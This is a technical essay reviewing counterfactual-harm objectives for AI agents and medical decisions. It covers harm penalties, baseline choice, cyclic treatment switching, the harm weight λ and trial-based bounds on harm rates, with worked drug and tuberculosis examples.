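With shared noise, harm depends on the gap between the standard deviations with and without the drug, and this gap is larger at 16.7 mg/day than at 19.3 mg/day. With separate noise, harm depends on how much the drug's effect varies from patient to patient, and this variation increases with the dose. The lower dose then produces less improvement but also less harm, so it is not strictly harmful compared with the higher dose.

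Both versions of the model predict the same distribution of outcomes at every dose, so no trial could distinguish between them. The example fails as printed, but the reversal illustrates well the idea behind Theorem 4 that the same outcome data can support opposite conclusions about which dose is more harmful.

### What the penalized agent has to know

The theorems prove that a bad shift exists for each reward, but they do not show how likely one is. The shifts in the proof of Theorem 4 are unusual because they change who is harmed without changing the outcome distribution of any action. Real changes in drugs or patients would usually alter survival rates too. The example of the reformulated drugs shows that a hand-tuned reward can also fail when survival rates change.

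A larger problem is that the two kinds of agent are compared unevenly. The penalized agent in Theorem 2 calculates harm from the correct causal model of the new environment, while the factual reward in Theorem 4 stays the same. Richens and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their results, taken at face value, assume knowledge of the causal model.

Suppose instead that the penalized agent in the drug example kept its old model. The survival rates would give it no reason to change the model, so it would still calculate that treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms ten patients in 100. It would choose treatment 1, the same mistake the agent with the hand-tuned reward makes. A designer who learned what the new drugs do could make the factual reward work again by moving the 0.5 penalty to deaths after treatment 1.

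The proof of Theorem 4 therefore applies to more than reward functions. It constructs two environments that produce identical outcome data, so no method that relies on those data alone can make the right choice in both. This includes a harm-penalized agent that learns its causal model from the same data. The harm penalty lets the agent use information about who would have survived anyway, but that information has to come from another source, such as an understanding of how the drug works.

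For the same reason, Theorem 4 applies to human feedback only if the resulting reward stays fixed. It would apply if the clinicians in Alice's case rated treatments once and the agent kept that reward forever. If they revised their ratings after learning about the reformulation, the reward would change, and the clinicians would be doing the counterfactual reasoning for the agent.

Some kinds of harm can also still be measured from the outcome after a shift. If the default is to keep $80 in cash whatever happens, the harm of an investment is any shortfall below $80, which a factual reward can include. The definition of outcome dependence allows a default with constant utility, so Theorem 4 needs an extra condition here. Similarly, a reward that takes the share price into account can measure the harm of Alice's share investment under any distribution of returns.

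### Which counterfactual goals data can support

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, identify more precisely when ideal data would determine which policy has the lower expected loss, where the loss may depend on all of a person's potential outcomes. They also assume that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. They find that the loss must be additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve only one potential outcome, plus a part that is the same for every action. A harm penalty is not additive because it depends on two potential outcomes jointly.

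Koch and Imai prove that with only two actions, every additive loss ranks policies in the same way as some ordinary loss, so counterfactuals add nothing to a loss that can be estimated from data. With three or more actions, an additive loss can rank policies in a way that no ordinary loss does. In one of their examples, a judge may release an arrestee, order supervision, or detain him until trial, and detention always prevents a new crime. The loss includes a penalty for each more lenient decision that would also have led to no crime. The average penalty for detention depends on the share of arrestees who would commit no crime if released and the share who would commit none if supervised, and each share can be estimated separately. An ordinary loss cannot include this penalty because it uses only the actual outcome, which is the same for everyone detained.

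An agent can therefore account for some unnecessary burdens without a full causal model, even where no factual reward would suffice. Koch and Imai also show that when outcomes are binary, every counterfactual loss becomes additive under monotonicity, which here means that the actions can be ordered so that nobody's outcome ever gets worse from one action to the next. If the first action in that order is to give no treatment, however, the assumption implies that treatment never harms anyone, so a harm penalty has no effect.

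### Whether the difference matters

The impossibility result matters only to someone who cares which patients would have survived anyway. Sawant and Stensrud favour an alternative they call interventionist harm, under which a treatment is harmful if it has lower average utility than standard care. An agent that maximizes expected utility can never be harmful in this sense if standard care is among its options. Under this definition, Theorems 3 and 4 no longer matter, but the original reason for preferring treatment 1 to treatment 2 also disappears.

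In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend counterfactual preferences against the charge of incoherence. They show that preferences over the full set of potential outcomes can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice under risk. Such preferences reduce to ordinary utility only with an additional axiom, under which the decision-maker is indifferent to what would have happened otherwise. A doctor who prefers treatment 1 rejects that axiom without being inconsistent, though the result does not require others to share her preference.

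The two environments in the proof of Theorem 4 may not always differ in reality. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, rejects the view that causes determine every outcome in advance, and defines counterfactual probabilities for settings that have no realistic structural causal model. If causes did not fully determine a patient's reaction to a drug, there might be no fact about which of the patients who died would have lived untreated. Two environments that differed only in that respect might then be the same environment described in two ways. This objection seems weak for an allergy, which a patient has or lacks before taking the drug.

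Even where the difference is real, an overseer may be unable to tell whether an agent has understood it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that chooses actions using an internal causal model and correctly predicts the effect of each action in its training environment. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two internal models fit the training environment equally well but disagree about patients who also take a drug that corrects their blood pressure. For these patients, one model implies success rates of 20% for the first treatment and 80% for the second, while the other implies 80% and 40%. The agent would choose the second treatment under one model and the first under the other, and its earlier behaviour would not show which model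 it had. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer cannot work out from an agent's behaviour alone how much harm the agent expects its decisions to cause.

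## Choosing the baseline that harm is measured against

In the two-treatment example, the default was to leave the patient untreated, and treatment 1 harmed nobody relative to that default. A hospital that already gives everyone treatment 2 might use that as the default instead. Of every 100 patients on treatment 1, 20 die, and 16 of those have no allergy and would have survived on treatment 2. Treatment 1 therefore harms 16 patients in 100 compared with the hospital's usual care. It also saves 16 who would have died from an allergic reaction to treatment 2, so survival is 80% with either treatment.

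The same model of the patients' traits gives the number harmed for every combination of action and default.

| Harmed per 100 patients | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No treatment | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 10 | 16 | 0 |

Because the two treatments have the same survival rate, an agent with any positive harm weight λ chooses treatment 1 under the first two defaults and treatment 2 under the third. Making a treatment the default also makes it harder to replace. With λ = 1 and treatment 2 as the default, the agent would switch to treatment 1 only if resistance to it fell enough for about 89% of patients to survive.

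### Inaction, placebo, standard care and existing policies

The counterfactual comparative account measures harm against what would have happened if the agent had not acted, which suggests inaction as the default. Richens and colleagues consider it more natural and more general to name a default action or policy, and they advise choosing one that fits the question. They suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo to measure the harm it does, and comparing negligent medical decisions with a standard clinical policy to measure the harm those decisions do.

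Whether a drug counts as harmful can depend on whether the default is a placebo or no treatment, because patients may improve simply from taking a pill. Suppose a patient's symptoms would improve by 5 points untreated, 8 on a placebo and 7 on the drug. The drug would benefit her by 2 points compared with no treatment, but harm her by 1 compared with the placebo. The placebo comparison isolates the drug's chemical effect. If no doctor would offer her a placebo, though, the comparison with no treatment is more relevant to her decision.

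Sawant and Stensrud use the existing standard of care as the default when there are several treatments. This fits the choice a hospital faces, but it also means that a new guideline can change a drug's classification from harmless to harmful even if the drug and the patients stay the same.

When the baseline is an existing policy, different people can have different defaults. Suppose a clinic gives treatment 2 to a randomly chosen half of its patients and nothing to the rest. Moving everyone to treatment 1 would harm 16 in 100 of the first group and nobody in the second, or 8 in 100 patients overall.

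### A default action or a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare a person's outcome with a default utility instead of a default action. The default utility, $d$, is a level of well-being that need not be the result of any particular action. Under their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- Her utility ends up below $d$.
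- Taking that action rather than some alternative caused the outcome she got rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if the alternative would also have left her at least as well off as she is now.

The second condition uses Halpern's definition of causation, which lets some facts stay fixed while the action changes. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before he is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. If we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, he survives without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. This handles preemption without Richens and colleagues' path-specific version of harm.

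The default utility $d$ separates harm from a failure to benefit. Beckers and colleagues consider a diner who thinks about tipping the waiter but decides not to. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, they would set $d$ at the waiter's utility with a tip, so the diner harms him. In European countries where waiters don't expect tips, they would set it at his utility without one, so the diner does no harm. They offer no general rule for choosing $d$, and they see the room for disagreement as an advantage because it shows what people disagree about. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdicts by changing the default action from tipping to not tipping.

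The two accounts give different answers when a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than her original illness. Suppose her utility was 0.7 with the illness and is 0.2 after the reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the harm is zero by definition, because the doctor took the default. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed her. With $d$ at 0.7, their definition counts this as harm, because her utility fell below $d$ and withholding the drug would have prevented the reaction.

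The distinction that Richens and colleagues draw between medicines and negligence suggests an answer. Their formula gives a harm of 0.5 if the default is a placebo, assuming it would have left the patient's illness unchanged, and zero if the default is following the guidelines. Zero seems right for judging whether the doctor was negligent, but an agent needs one default for its objective. If that default is following the guidelines, the harm penalty can never count against following them, however many patients have allergic reactions. Only the ordinary utility term would then give the agent a reason to do better.

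A default utility also has difficulties, because the second condition depends on which alternatives the model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. His utility is 0.5 for hitting the fence, 0 for hitting the other car and 1 for being unhurt. If the default action is to carry on, steering into the fence did not harm him. If the default utility is 1, it did harm him, but not strictly, because carrying on would have been worse. Bob claims that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option and he is right, the harm is strict.

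The same condition affects the two-treatment example. If $d$ is the utility of survival and both drugs are available, treatment 1 harms at least the 16 patients in 100 who die on it but would have lived on treatment 2. It harms them even though it had no effect on them and the disease killed them.

The definition also determines only whether harm occurred in a known outcome, whereas an agent needs to forecast how much harm its actions would cause. Penalizing any shortfall below a fixed $d$ would not distinguish treatments 1 and 2, because 20 in 100 patients die on either. Beckers and colleagues develop a quantitative version in a companion paper, *Quantifying harm*. They argue that it is not always appropriate to sum individual harms weighted by their probabilities, as an expected-harm penalty does.

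### Three tuberculosis treatments

With more than two options, a hospital might compare them in pairs and use its current treatment as the default each time. Sawant and Stensrud construct a hypothetical example in which this leads the hospital to switch treatments until it returns to the one it started with. The patients have latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease, and the options are no treatment, strong antibiotics and weak antibiotics. Strong antibiotics cause nausea, so half of the patients take them irregularly and develop an infection that resists even strong drugs. Weak antibiotics have no side effects but usually fail to clear the infection, which then becomes resistant to weak drugs. Each outcome's utility is its rank from worst to best.

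| Outcome | Utility | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Death within a year | 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuberculosis resistant to strong drugs | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tuberculosis resistant to weak drugs | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Latent tuberculosis | 4 | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cured with side effects | 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cured without side effects | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
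| Expected utility | | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The hospital starts with no treatment and switches to a new option whenever it would help at least as many patients as it would harm. No two options give a patient the same outcome, so each switch would leave every patient either better or worse off.

Strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for at least half of patients, because the half they cure would have died or stayed infected without them. The share is as high as two thirds if everyone who would have died untreated instead survives with a resistant infection. The hospital therefore switches to strong antibiotics.

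Weak antibiotics then do better than strong ones for at least half of patients, because anyone who would develop the most resistant infection on strong antibiotics is better off with either result of the weak ones. If the patients cured by weak antibiotics are among those strong antibiotics would have cured with side effects, the share again rises to two thirds, and the hospital switches again.

But leaving patients untreated is better than giving them weak antibiotics for at least two thirds of them, and possibly for five sixths. Five sixths would keep a latent infection if untreated, and five sixths would develop a resistant one on weak antibiotics, so both must be true of at least two thirds. The hospital therefore goes back to no treatment, although every switch satisfied its rule. If each patient's three outcomes were independent, the three switches would improve the outcome for 58%,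 58% and 69% of patients.

Sawant and Stensrud say the circle arises because the rule counts people and ignores how much each one gains or loses. A sixth of patients escape death in the first comparison, and up to a sixth escape only side effects in the second, but the rule gives both groups the same weight. If the only outcomes are survival and death, every gain and loss is the same size, so the circle can't arise.

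The other cause is that the default changes with each comparison. The hospital judges strong antibiotics against no treatment, weak antibiotics against strong ones, and no treatment against weak ones, so the three judgments need not be consistent.

Their remedy is to rank treatments by expected utility, which always gives a consistent order. But someone must put a number on each outcome, and the order depends heavily on those numbers. With utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 from worst to best, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last. With 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed. Sawant and Stensrud state that suitable numbers can produce any order of the three treatments, even if better outcomes always have higher utilities.

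### Keeping the default fixed

Using a single default for all comparisons also prevents circular rankings, because each action then has one harm rate, one expected harm and one harm-penalized score, and actions can be ranked by any of these. The table gives the harm rates in the tuberculosis example, assuming each patient's outcomes are independent.

| Default | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
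|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No treatment | 0% | 42% | 69% |
| Strong antibiotics | 58% | 0% | 42% |
| Weak antibiotics | 31% | 58% | 0% |

Each row gives a consistent ranking, but each default comes first in its own row, and the three rankings otherwise differ. The ranking also depends on how harm is measured. Compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm more patients than strong ones, but each harmed patient loses less, so the expected harm is lower (0.69 against 0.83). All three options have the same expected utility, so a harm-penalized agent with any positive λ chooses its default.

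### Changing the default safely

A hospital may still want to update its default as care improves. It can do so without going in circles if it takes the size of each gain and loss into account. Suppose it replaces its current treatment only when the new one's expected benefit is at least 1+λ times its expected harm, with the current treatment as the default. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the change in expected utility, so every switch satisfies

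$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{new}}]-\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{old}}]=\mathbb{E}[b]-\mathbb{E}[h]\;\ge\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[h]\;\ge\;0.$$

No switch can lower expected utility. If a hospital returned to its first treatment, its expected utility would be the same as at the start, so no switch could have raised it either. If λ is above zero, each switch must then have zero expected harm, and therefore zero expected benefit. The hospital can therefore cycle only among treatments that leave each patient's utility unchanged. If λ = 0, it can still cycle among treatments with equal expected utility, including the three for tuberculosis.

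If the rule allows a switch from A to B and another from B to C, it also allows a direct switch from A to C. This is because the gains in expected utility add up over the two steps, and no patient can lose more from the direct switch than she loses in total from the two separate ones.

This protection holds even if the hospital's model of who is harmed is badly wrong. The hospital needs accurate estimates of average utility, which a trial can provide, and a harm estimate that is not negative. If it switches only when the gain in average utility is at least λ times the harm estimate, average utility cannot fall. A wrong harm estimate can still make the hospital reject a good treatment or accept one that harms more people than it expects.

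The rule does not always choose between two treatments. In the tuberculosis example, the hospital keeps whichever treatment it started with for any positive λ, because expected benefit equals expected harm in every comparison. Two hospitals with the same patients and values could therefore end up with different treatments.

A hospital that counts only how many patients are helped or harmed can still cycle between treatments after it adds a harm weight λ. Suppose it requires a switch to help at least 1+λ patients for each one harmed. If outcomes are independent, strong antibiotics help 1.4 patients for each one they harm compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics have the same ratio compared with strong ones. For any λ up to 0.4, the hospital still switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. Above λ = 1, the rule never allows the switch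 from no treatment to strong antibiotics, however the outcomes are correlated.

### What the axioms of rational choice rule out

Cyclic choices are usually a sign of irrational preferences, because someone could charge the decision-maker a small fee for each switch and eventually return her to where she started, but poorer. Koch and colleagues defend counterfactual preferences against this objection by having the decision-maker rank combinations of an action and a population, rather than ranking treatments by the outcomes they produce. The population includes the joint distribution of everyone's potential outcomes.

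They apply the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to these combinations. The decision-maker must be able to compare any two (completeness), and her preferences must not be circular (transitivity). Mixing two combinations with the same third one, in the same proportions, must not change which she prefers (independence), and small enough changes in probability must not overturn a strict preference (continuity). Koch and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank combinations by the expected value of some counterfactual utility. Koch and Imai rely on this result when they ask which counterfactual losses data can support.

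Completeness is demanding here because the decision-maker must rank, for example, one drug in a city of mostly robust patients against another drug in a city where many are allergic. She must also rank policies that nobody could carry out, such as treating exactly the people who would benefit.

Koch and colleagues also show that the utility is additive, and so identifiable from data, if and only if the decision-maker accepts a further axiom. The axiom requires her to be indifferent to which potential outcomes occur together in the same person, as long as the share of people with each outcome under each action stays the same. A harm-averse decision-maker who cares whether an allergy affects patients who would have lived or patients who would have died anyway must reject this axiom.

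In the tuberculosis example, Koch and colleagues treat the three pairwise choices as separate decision problems. Strong antibiotics when the alternative is no treatment then count as a different option from strong antibiotics when the alternative is weak ones. This makes six options instead of three, so the three preferences don't form a cycle.

This is a valid defence of the preferences, but a hospital that applies the pairwise rule would still go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and back again. Koch and colleagues accept that preferences can remain circular when they concern only treatments and their outcomes. To choose among three treatments, they recommend a single utility function that takes all three potential outcomes into account, which gives each treatment one score and makes the ranking consistent.

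The drawback is that the ranking of two treatments can depend on a third that is unavailable. Suppose a treatment's score is the average number of alternatives that would have left the patient worse off. With only two options and independent outcomes, strong antibiotics score 0.58 and no treatment scores 0.42. With weak antibiotics as a third option, no treatment scores 1.11 and strong antibiotics score 1.00, so the ranking reverses. It stays reversed even if the hospital has no weak antibiotics in stock, as long as the utility function still includes them.

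A harm penalty with a fixed default is also a single utility function of this kind, but it avoids this reversal. Each action's score depends only on its own outcomes and the default's, so adding or removing any other treatment doesn't change how the rest are ranked.

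## How much extra weight harm should get, and the case for none

With a fixed default, a harm-penalized objective ranks treatments consistently, but the ranking still depends on λ. When the outcome is survival, λ has a concrete meaning. It is the largest number of extra deaths overall that the agent will accept to avoid harming one person. Suppose option A has more survivors and option B harms fewer people. The agent chooses B if

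$$\text{survivors}_A-\text{survivors}_B<\lambda\,(\text{harmed}_A-\text{harmed}_B).$$

With λ = 2, the agent accepts a net loss of up to two lives for each person it avoids harming. At that limit, one person whom A would have killed lives, but three whom A would have saved die. Even a small λ can increase deaths. In the earlier variant where treatment 2 cured 81% of patients, a value just above 0.105 led to ten more deaths per 1,000. Richens and colleagues used values up to 100 in their dose model, where harm was measured in symptom points. Applied to survival, a λ of 100 would let the agent accept almost 100 extra deaths to avoid causing one.

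Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) state in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* that more people will in general die if policy-makers maximize a counterfactual utility. An agent that maximizes survival already picks the option with the fewest deaths, so an agent that picks any other option must accept more deaths. Stensrud also co-authored the tuberculosis example.

The penalty causes no extra deaths when it only breaks ties. Theorem 2 of Richens and colleagues, which rules out strictly harmful actions, holds for any λ above zero. The wish to avoid pointless harm therefore justifies a tie-breaker, but a larger λ needs a separate defence.

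### A table of values for four types of patient

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang express the same preference without a penalty term, using a utility function that assigns a value to each action for each type of patient. If the default is no treatment and survival is worth 1, the harm-penalized objective corresponds to these values.

| Type of patient | Not treated | Treated | Gain from treating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
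| Survives either way | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Saved by treatment | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmed by treatment | 1 | −λ | −(1+λ) |
| Dies either way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A treatment's score is the average of the "treated" column, with each row weighted by that type's share of patients. With any positive λ, the table has the asymmetry that Ben-Michael and colleagues take "do no harm" to imply.

A table can also express preferences that a harm penalty can't. Koch and Imai point out that a table can reward a doctor more for treating someone who would otherwise have died than for treating someone who would have lived anyway, although both patients survive. If the gain from saving a patient rose from 1 to 1+λ, saving and harming would have equal weight again, and the agent would go back to ranking treatments by survival.

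Sarvet and Stensrud question the asymmetry itself. Withholding the drug from a patient it would kill saves a life, and so does giving it to a patient who would die without it. The table gives the first decision a higher value because it counts giving the drug as doing something and withholding it as doing nothing.

### Why a caused death might count for more

Many people believe that killing someone is worse than letting someone die. If a surgeon killed a healthy visitor and used her organs to save two patients, one more person would be alive on balance, but most people would condemn the surgeon. A positive λ builds a similar judgment into an agent.

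Medicine rarely resembles the surgeon's case, though. The visitor suffers all the harm and gains nothing, and the surgeon knows in advance who will die. A patient who takes treatment 2 accepts a one in ten chance of harm for a four in ten chance of being saved. Someone could refuse to kill the visitor and still offer patients the treatment.

Researchers also appeal to the medical rule "first, do no harm" to justify giving harm extra weight. *The Application Matters* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog by one of his co-authors, examines this appeal. The rule isn't in the Hippocratic Oath, and the post cites Cedric Smith, who traced it to the seventeenth-century English physician Thomas Sydenham. A Hippocratic text does tell doctors to help, or at least to do no harm, which the post interprets as a commitment to respect each patient rather than a constraint on a calculation.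 Louis Lasagna, an American physician, warned that a doctor who followed the rule literally would deny everyone important therapy, since only inert remedies are sure to be harmless. His advice to balance possible gains against possible harm is sensible, but it doesn't set a value for λ and is compatible with zero.

Professional standards don't clearly support a positive λ either. Sarvet and Stensrud cite the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who hold that doctors must avoid imposing risks of harm and that the standard for judging doctors is due care. If trials show that a new treatment is no worse on average than the old one, a doctor can meet that standard with either, even if the new one kills some patients the old one would have saved.

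Another reason to give harm extra weight is that agents are responsible for the losses they cause. Malpractice law seems to reflect this, since American courts ask the counterfactual question of whether the patient would have escaped injury "but for" the doctor's action. On the interpretation that Sarvet and Stensrud discuss, however, the doctor is liable only if the answer could have been determined at the time of treatment, meaning that the patient was certain to die with the treatment and certain to live without it. An agent that maximizes survival would withhold the treatment from such a patient anyway, so on this reading the law gives no reason to add weight to harm when the outcome is uncertain.

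Richens and colleagues defend large weights in medicine by arguing that treatments need a high ratio of benefit to harm. A doctor who required a treatment to save ten patients for each one it harmed would have a λ of 9. But doctors usually discuss ratios between different outcomes, such as pain relief and serious bleeding, and a trial can measure the average effect on each. A doctor who wants relief for at least ten patients per serious bleed may think that a bleed is ten times as bad as the pain. Ordinary expected utility can represent that judgment with λ = 0, so a demand for high benefit-to-risk ratios is weak evidence for a large λ.

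### The case for using survival alone

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, argue for ignoring counterfactual harm entirely. Their rule is to treat a patient if treatment gives her a better chance of recovery, given everything known about her. No other rule that uses the same information produces more recoveries, so they find it hard to see how a different rule could be ethical.

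They also argue that thinking about a patient's unobserved type cannot improve the decision. With treatment 2, for example, the number of patients harmed depends on whether the allergy affects people who would have lived untreated, but a patient's chance of surviving on the drug is 80% either way.

Sarvet and Stensrud call this approach interventionist because it uses only what an experiment could measure under each action. It can still be personal. If a test detects the allergy, the doctor compares survival among people with the same test result. Sarvet and Stensrud promote neither approach, but they raise an accountability problem for the counterfactual one. No patient ever learns which type she was, so a hospital can count the deaths under a policy but not the patients the policy harmed. Nobody can therefore check by direct observation whether the policy achieved the counterfactual utility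 its designers wanted.

### Men and women with the same average effect

Dawid and Senn were responding to Mueller and Pearl (2022), who claim in *Personalized Decision Making* that average effects leave out information that patients need. In their hypothetical example, a randomized trial finds that 49% of patients survive a deadly disease with a drug and 21% without it, in men and women alike. A survey then follows patients who are free to choose, and 70% of each sex take the drug. Among men, 70% survive whether they take it or not. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who decline it.

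Combining the trial with the survey shows whom the drug harms. Of every 100 men, 70 would take the drug, and 49 of these survive on it. According to the trial, 49 men in 100 would survive if everyone took it. The men who choose the drug account for all 49 survivors, so none of the 30 who decline it would have survived on it. In the survey, 21 of those 30 survive without it, so the drug would have killed them. The rest of the table follows by the same reasoning.

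| Per 100 people of each sex | Men who take it (70) | Men who decline it (30) | Women who take it (70) | Women who decline it (30) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Would survive with the drug | 49 | 0 | 19 | 30 |
| Would survive without it | 0 | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Saved by the drug | 49 | 0 | 19 | 9 |
| Harmed by the drug | 0 | 21 | 0 | 0 |

The drug saves 49 men and harms 21, but it saves 28 women and harms none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take it without hesitation but a man has a real decision to make.

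The calculation assumes that the trial and the survey cover the same kind of people, and that a patient fares the same whether she chose the drug or a trial assigned it to her. Dawid and Senn think the first assumption is very unlikely to hold. They cite TARGET, a trial of arthritis drugs with two sub-studies that had nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two sub-studies differed substantially at the start, and outcomes differed between the sub-studies even among patients on the same drug.

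They also consider a harm-averse doctor who doesn't know whether a man would have chosen the drug. Suppose she treats only when the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm, which corresponds to λ = 2. For these men, the 49% probability of benefit is less than three times the 21% probability of harm, so she treats none of them, and survival falls from 49% to 21%. Any λ above about 1.33 has the same result.

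Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, offer a better solution by counting the patient's own intention as a relevant feature. The drug raises survival from 0% to 70% among men who would choose to take it, but lowers it from 70% to 0% among men who would decline it. A doctor who maximizes survival and asks each man what he would choose will treat only the first group, and 70% of the men in each group will live. She can identify the men at risk from the drug without using a counterfactual utility.

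Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this agreement is general. Trial and survey data together establish that a treatment harms someone if and only if they show that it lowers average survival among those who would take it or among those who would decline it. The theorem concerns only whether the data reveal any harm. The two approaches can still lead to different decisions, as they do for the men when the doctor doesn't ask.

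Another result limits how much that disagreement matters. Whenever such data determine a positive harm rate exactly, as they do for the men, the treatment would either save nobody or harm nobody within each intention group. A doctor who knows the patient's intention then faces no trade-off, so the value of λ makes no difference. Mueller and Pearl's example therefore gives good reason to collect survey data and ask patients what they want, but little reason to choose a large λ.

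### Whom the harm rate should matter to

Mueller and Pearl give a simpler example that isolates the patient's own interest. Suppose a drug relieves pain, and a trial finds the same 10% death rate with and without it. The drug may affect nobody's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Mueller and Pearl expect everyone to want the drug in the first case. In the second, they expect it to scare away people who can bear the pain and attract those suffering enough to risk death for a chance of recovery.

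For a patient who cares only about survival and pain, the two cases are the same. Her chance of dying is 10% in both cases, with or without the drug. The drug relieves her pain, so she should take it. Mueller and Pearl themselves emphasize that she cannot know whether she is one of the people the drug would save or one it would kill. Sawant and Stensrud say the same of their tuberculosis patients.

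Mueller and Pearl also mention patients with private evidence, such as someone whose cousin died after taking the drug. If that evidence is relevant, it changes the patient's chance of survival, and expected utility already takes it into account. A patient without such evidence can have reason to refuse only if she cares about something besides her chance of survival. For example, she might dread dying from her own decision more than dying from the disease. That preference is not irrational, and a positive λ in her own utility function could represent it.

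A λ that a doctor chooses on a patient's behalf is harder to justify. If the men in the other example don't know their type and care only about living, each would choose a 49% chance of survival over a 21% chance. A doctor with λ = 2 would overrule them all to protect 21 in 100 whom she can't identify. *The Application Matters* likewise argues that the trade-off between benefits and risks depends on the patient's values, so a doctor shouldn't settle it alone.

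A regulator has good reason to care about the harm rate even with λ set to zero, because it measures how many lives better information could save. If a test could identify everyone whom a drug would harm, doctors could withhold the drug from them, and survival would rise by the harm rate. It would rise from 49% to 70% for men and stay the same for women. Mueller and Pearl make this argument for seeking a biological marker in men. Average effects alone would not show that the search was worthwhile.

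A regulator might also want to give harm extra weight to protect public trust. If people hear of deaths after an approved treatment, they may refuse other treatments that would help them. But those deaths include patients who would have died anyway, so a penalty on lost trust would address this concern more directly than a penalty on counterfactual harm.

Fairness between groups is a more promising reason to give harm extra weight. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the companion paper by Beckers and colleagues, notes that this debate has dealt only with harm to a single individual and suggests that questions about harm to groups also apply to medicine. A regulator could reasonably object to a drug whose victims all came from one community while others got the benefits. But if she can identify that community, she can detect the problem by checking average survival within it. Applying a single λ to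 the whole population would not help her detect it, because λ ignores who is harmed.

### Testing a value of λ before using it

Gelman and Mikhaeil devised an example, retold in *The Application Matters*, in which even a modest λ leads to a strange recommendation. Someone must play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun but may switch to a seven-chamber gun, and each gun holds one bullet. Switching lowers the chance of death from 1/6 to 1/7. If the outcomes with the two guns are independent, switching saves the player with probability 6/42 and kills a player who would have lived with probability 5/42. At λ = 1, a life saved counts as +1 and a death caused as −2, so switching scores −4/42. The agent therefore stays with the more dangerous gun, as it would for any λ above 0.2.

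In a reply quoted in the post, Koch and co-authors say that the same choice can be reasonable in another setting. A doctor might prefer standard care because she gives priority to avoiding adverse counterfactual outcomes. The post accepts that intuitions about guns can't settle what doctors should value. The reply shows that a doctor could have this preference, but it gives other doctors no reason to adopt it.

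The result is strange partly because the default is the six-chamber gun, and there is no moral reason to use that gun as the baseline. If the default were not to play at all, each gun's harm rate would equal its death rate, and the agent would prefer the seven-chamber gun at any λ. In medicine, though, the default is often a treatment that fails to save some patients, so the same difficulty can arise.

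The arithmetic of the example extends to any two treatments with independent outcomes. If $p$ is the probability of death under the default and $q$ the probability under the new treatment, the agent switches only if

$$\frac{p}{1-p}>(1+\lambda)\,\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With λ = 1, the new treatment must at least halve the odds of death. A drug that cut deaths from 2% to 1.5% would prevent 50 deaths per 10,000 patients, but the agent would reject it. With λ = 100, the drug would have to cut deaths from 2% to about 0.02%. Assuming independence probably overstates the harm in most diseases, because frail patients tend to do badly on either treatment. Still, an agent that has a large λ and assumes independence will turn down almost every improvement in care.

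It is therefore safer to choose λ by examining the decisions it would change than by picking a number that sounds cautious. For each choice, the designer can calculate the λ at which the recommendation changes and how many additional deaths would result. For the men in Mueller and Pearl's example, the recommendation changes at a λ of 1.33, and 28 more in every 100 would die. For the women there is no threshold, because the drug harms none of them. Patients and doctors can judge these figures without agreeing on an exact λ, although the thresholds are only as reliable as the estimates of harm used to calculate them.

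## Estimating harm when only one outcome per person is seen

A designer who has chosen a default and a value of λ still needs an estimate of harm. A trial can bound the harm rate but cannot determine it exactly. When the outcome is binary, such as survival, the survival rates in the trial's two arms are enough to calculate the lowest and highest possible harm rates.

### The range a trial allows

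Let $p_0=P(Y(0)=1)$ be the share of patients who would survive under the default and $p_1=P(Y(1)=1)$ the share who would survive under the treatment. The harm rate is $H=P(Y(0)=1,\,Y(1)=0)$, the share who would survive under the default but die under the treatment.

Every harmed patient survives under the default, so $H$ cannot exceed $p_0$. Every harmed patient also dies under the treatment, so $H$ cannot exceed $1-p_1$. For the lower limit, note that the treatment changes the survival rate by the share it saves minus the share it harms. The share it saves cannot be negative, so $H$ is at least $p_0-p_1$, and it cannot be negative either. Together these give

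$$\max\{0,\;p_0-p_1\}\;\le\;H\;\le\;\min\{p_0,\;1-p_1\}.$$

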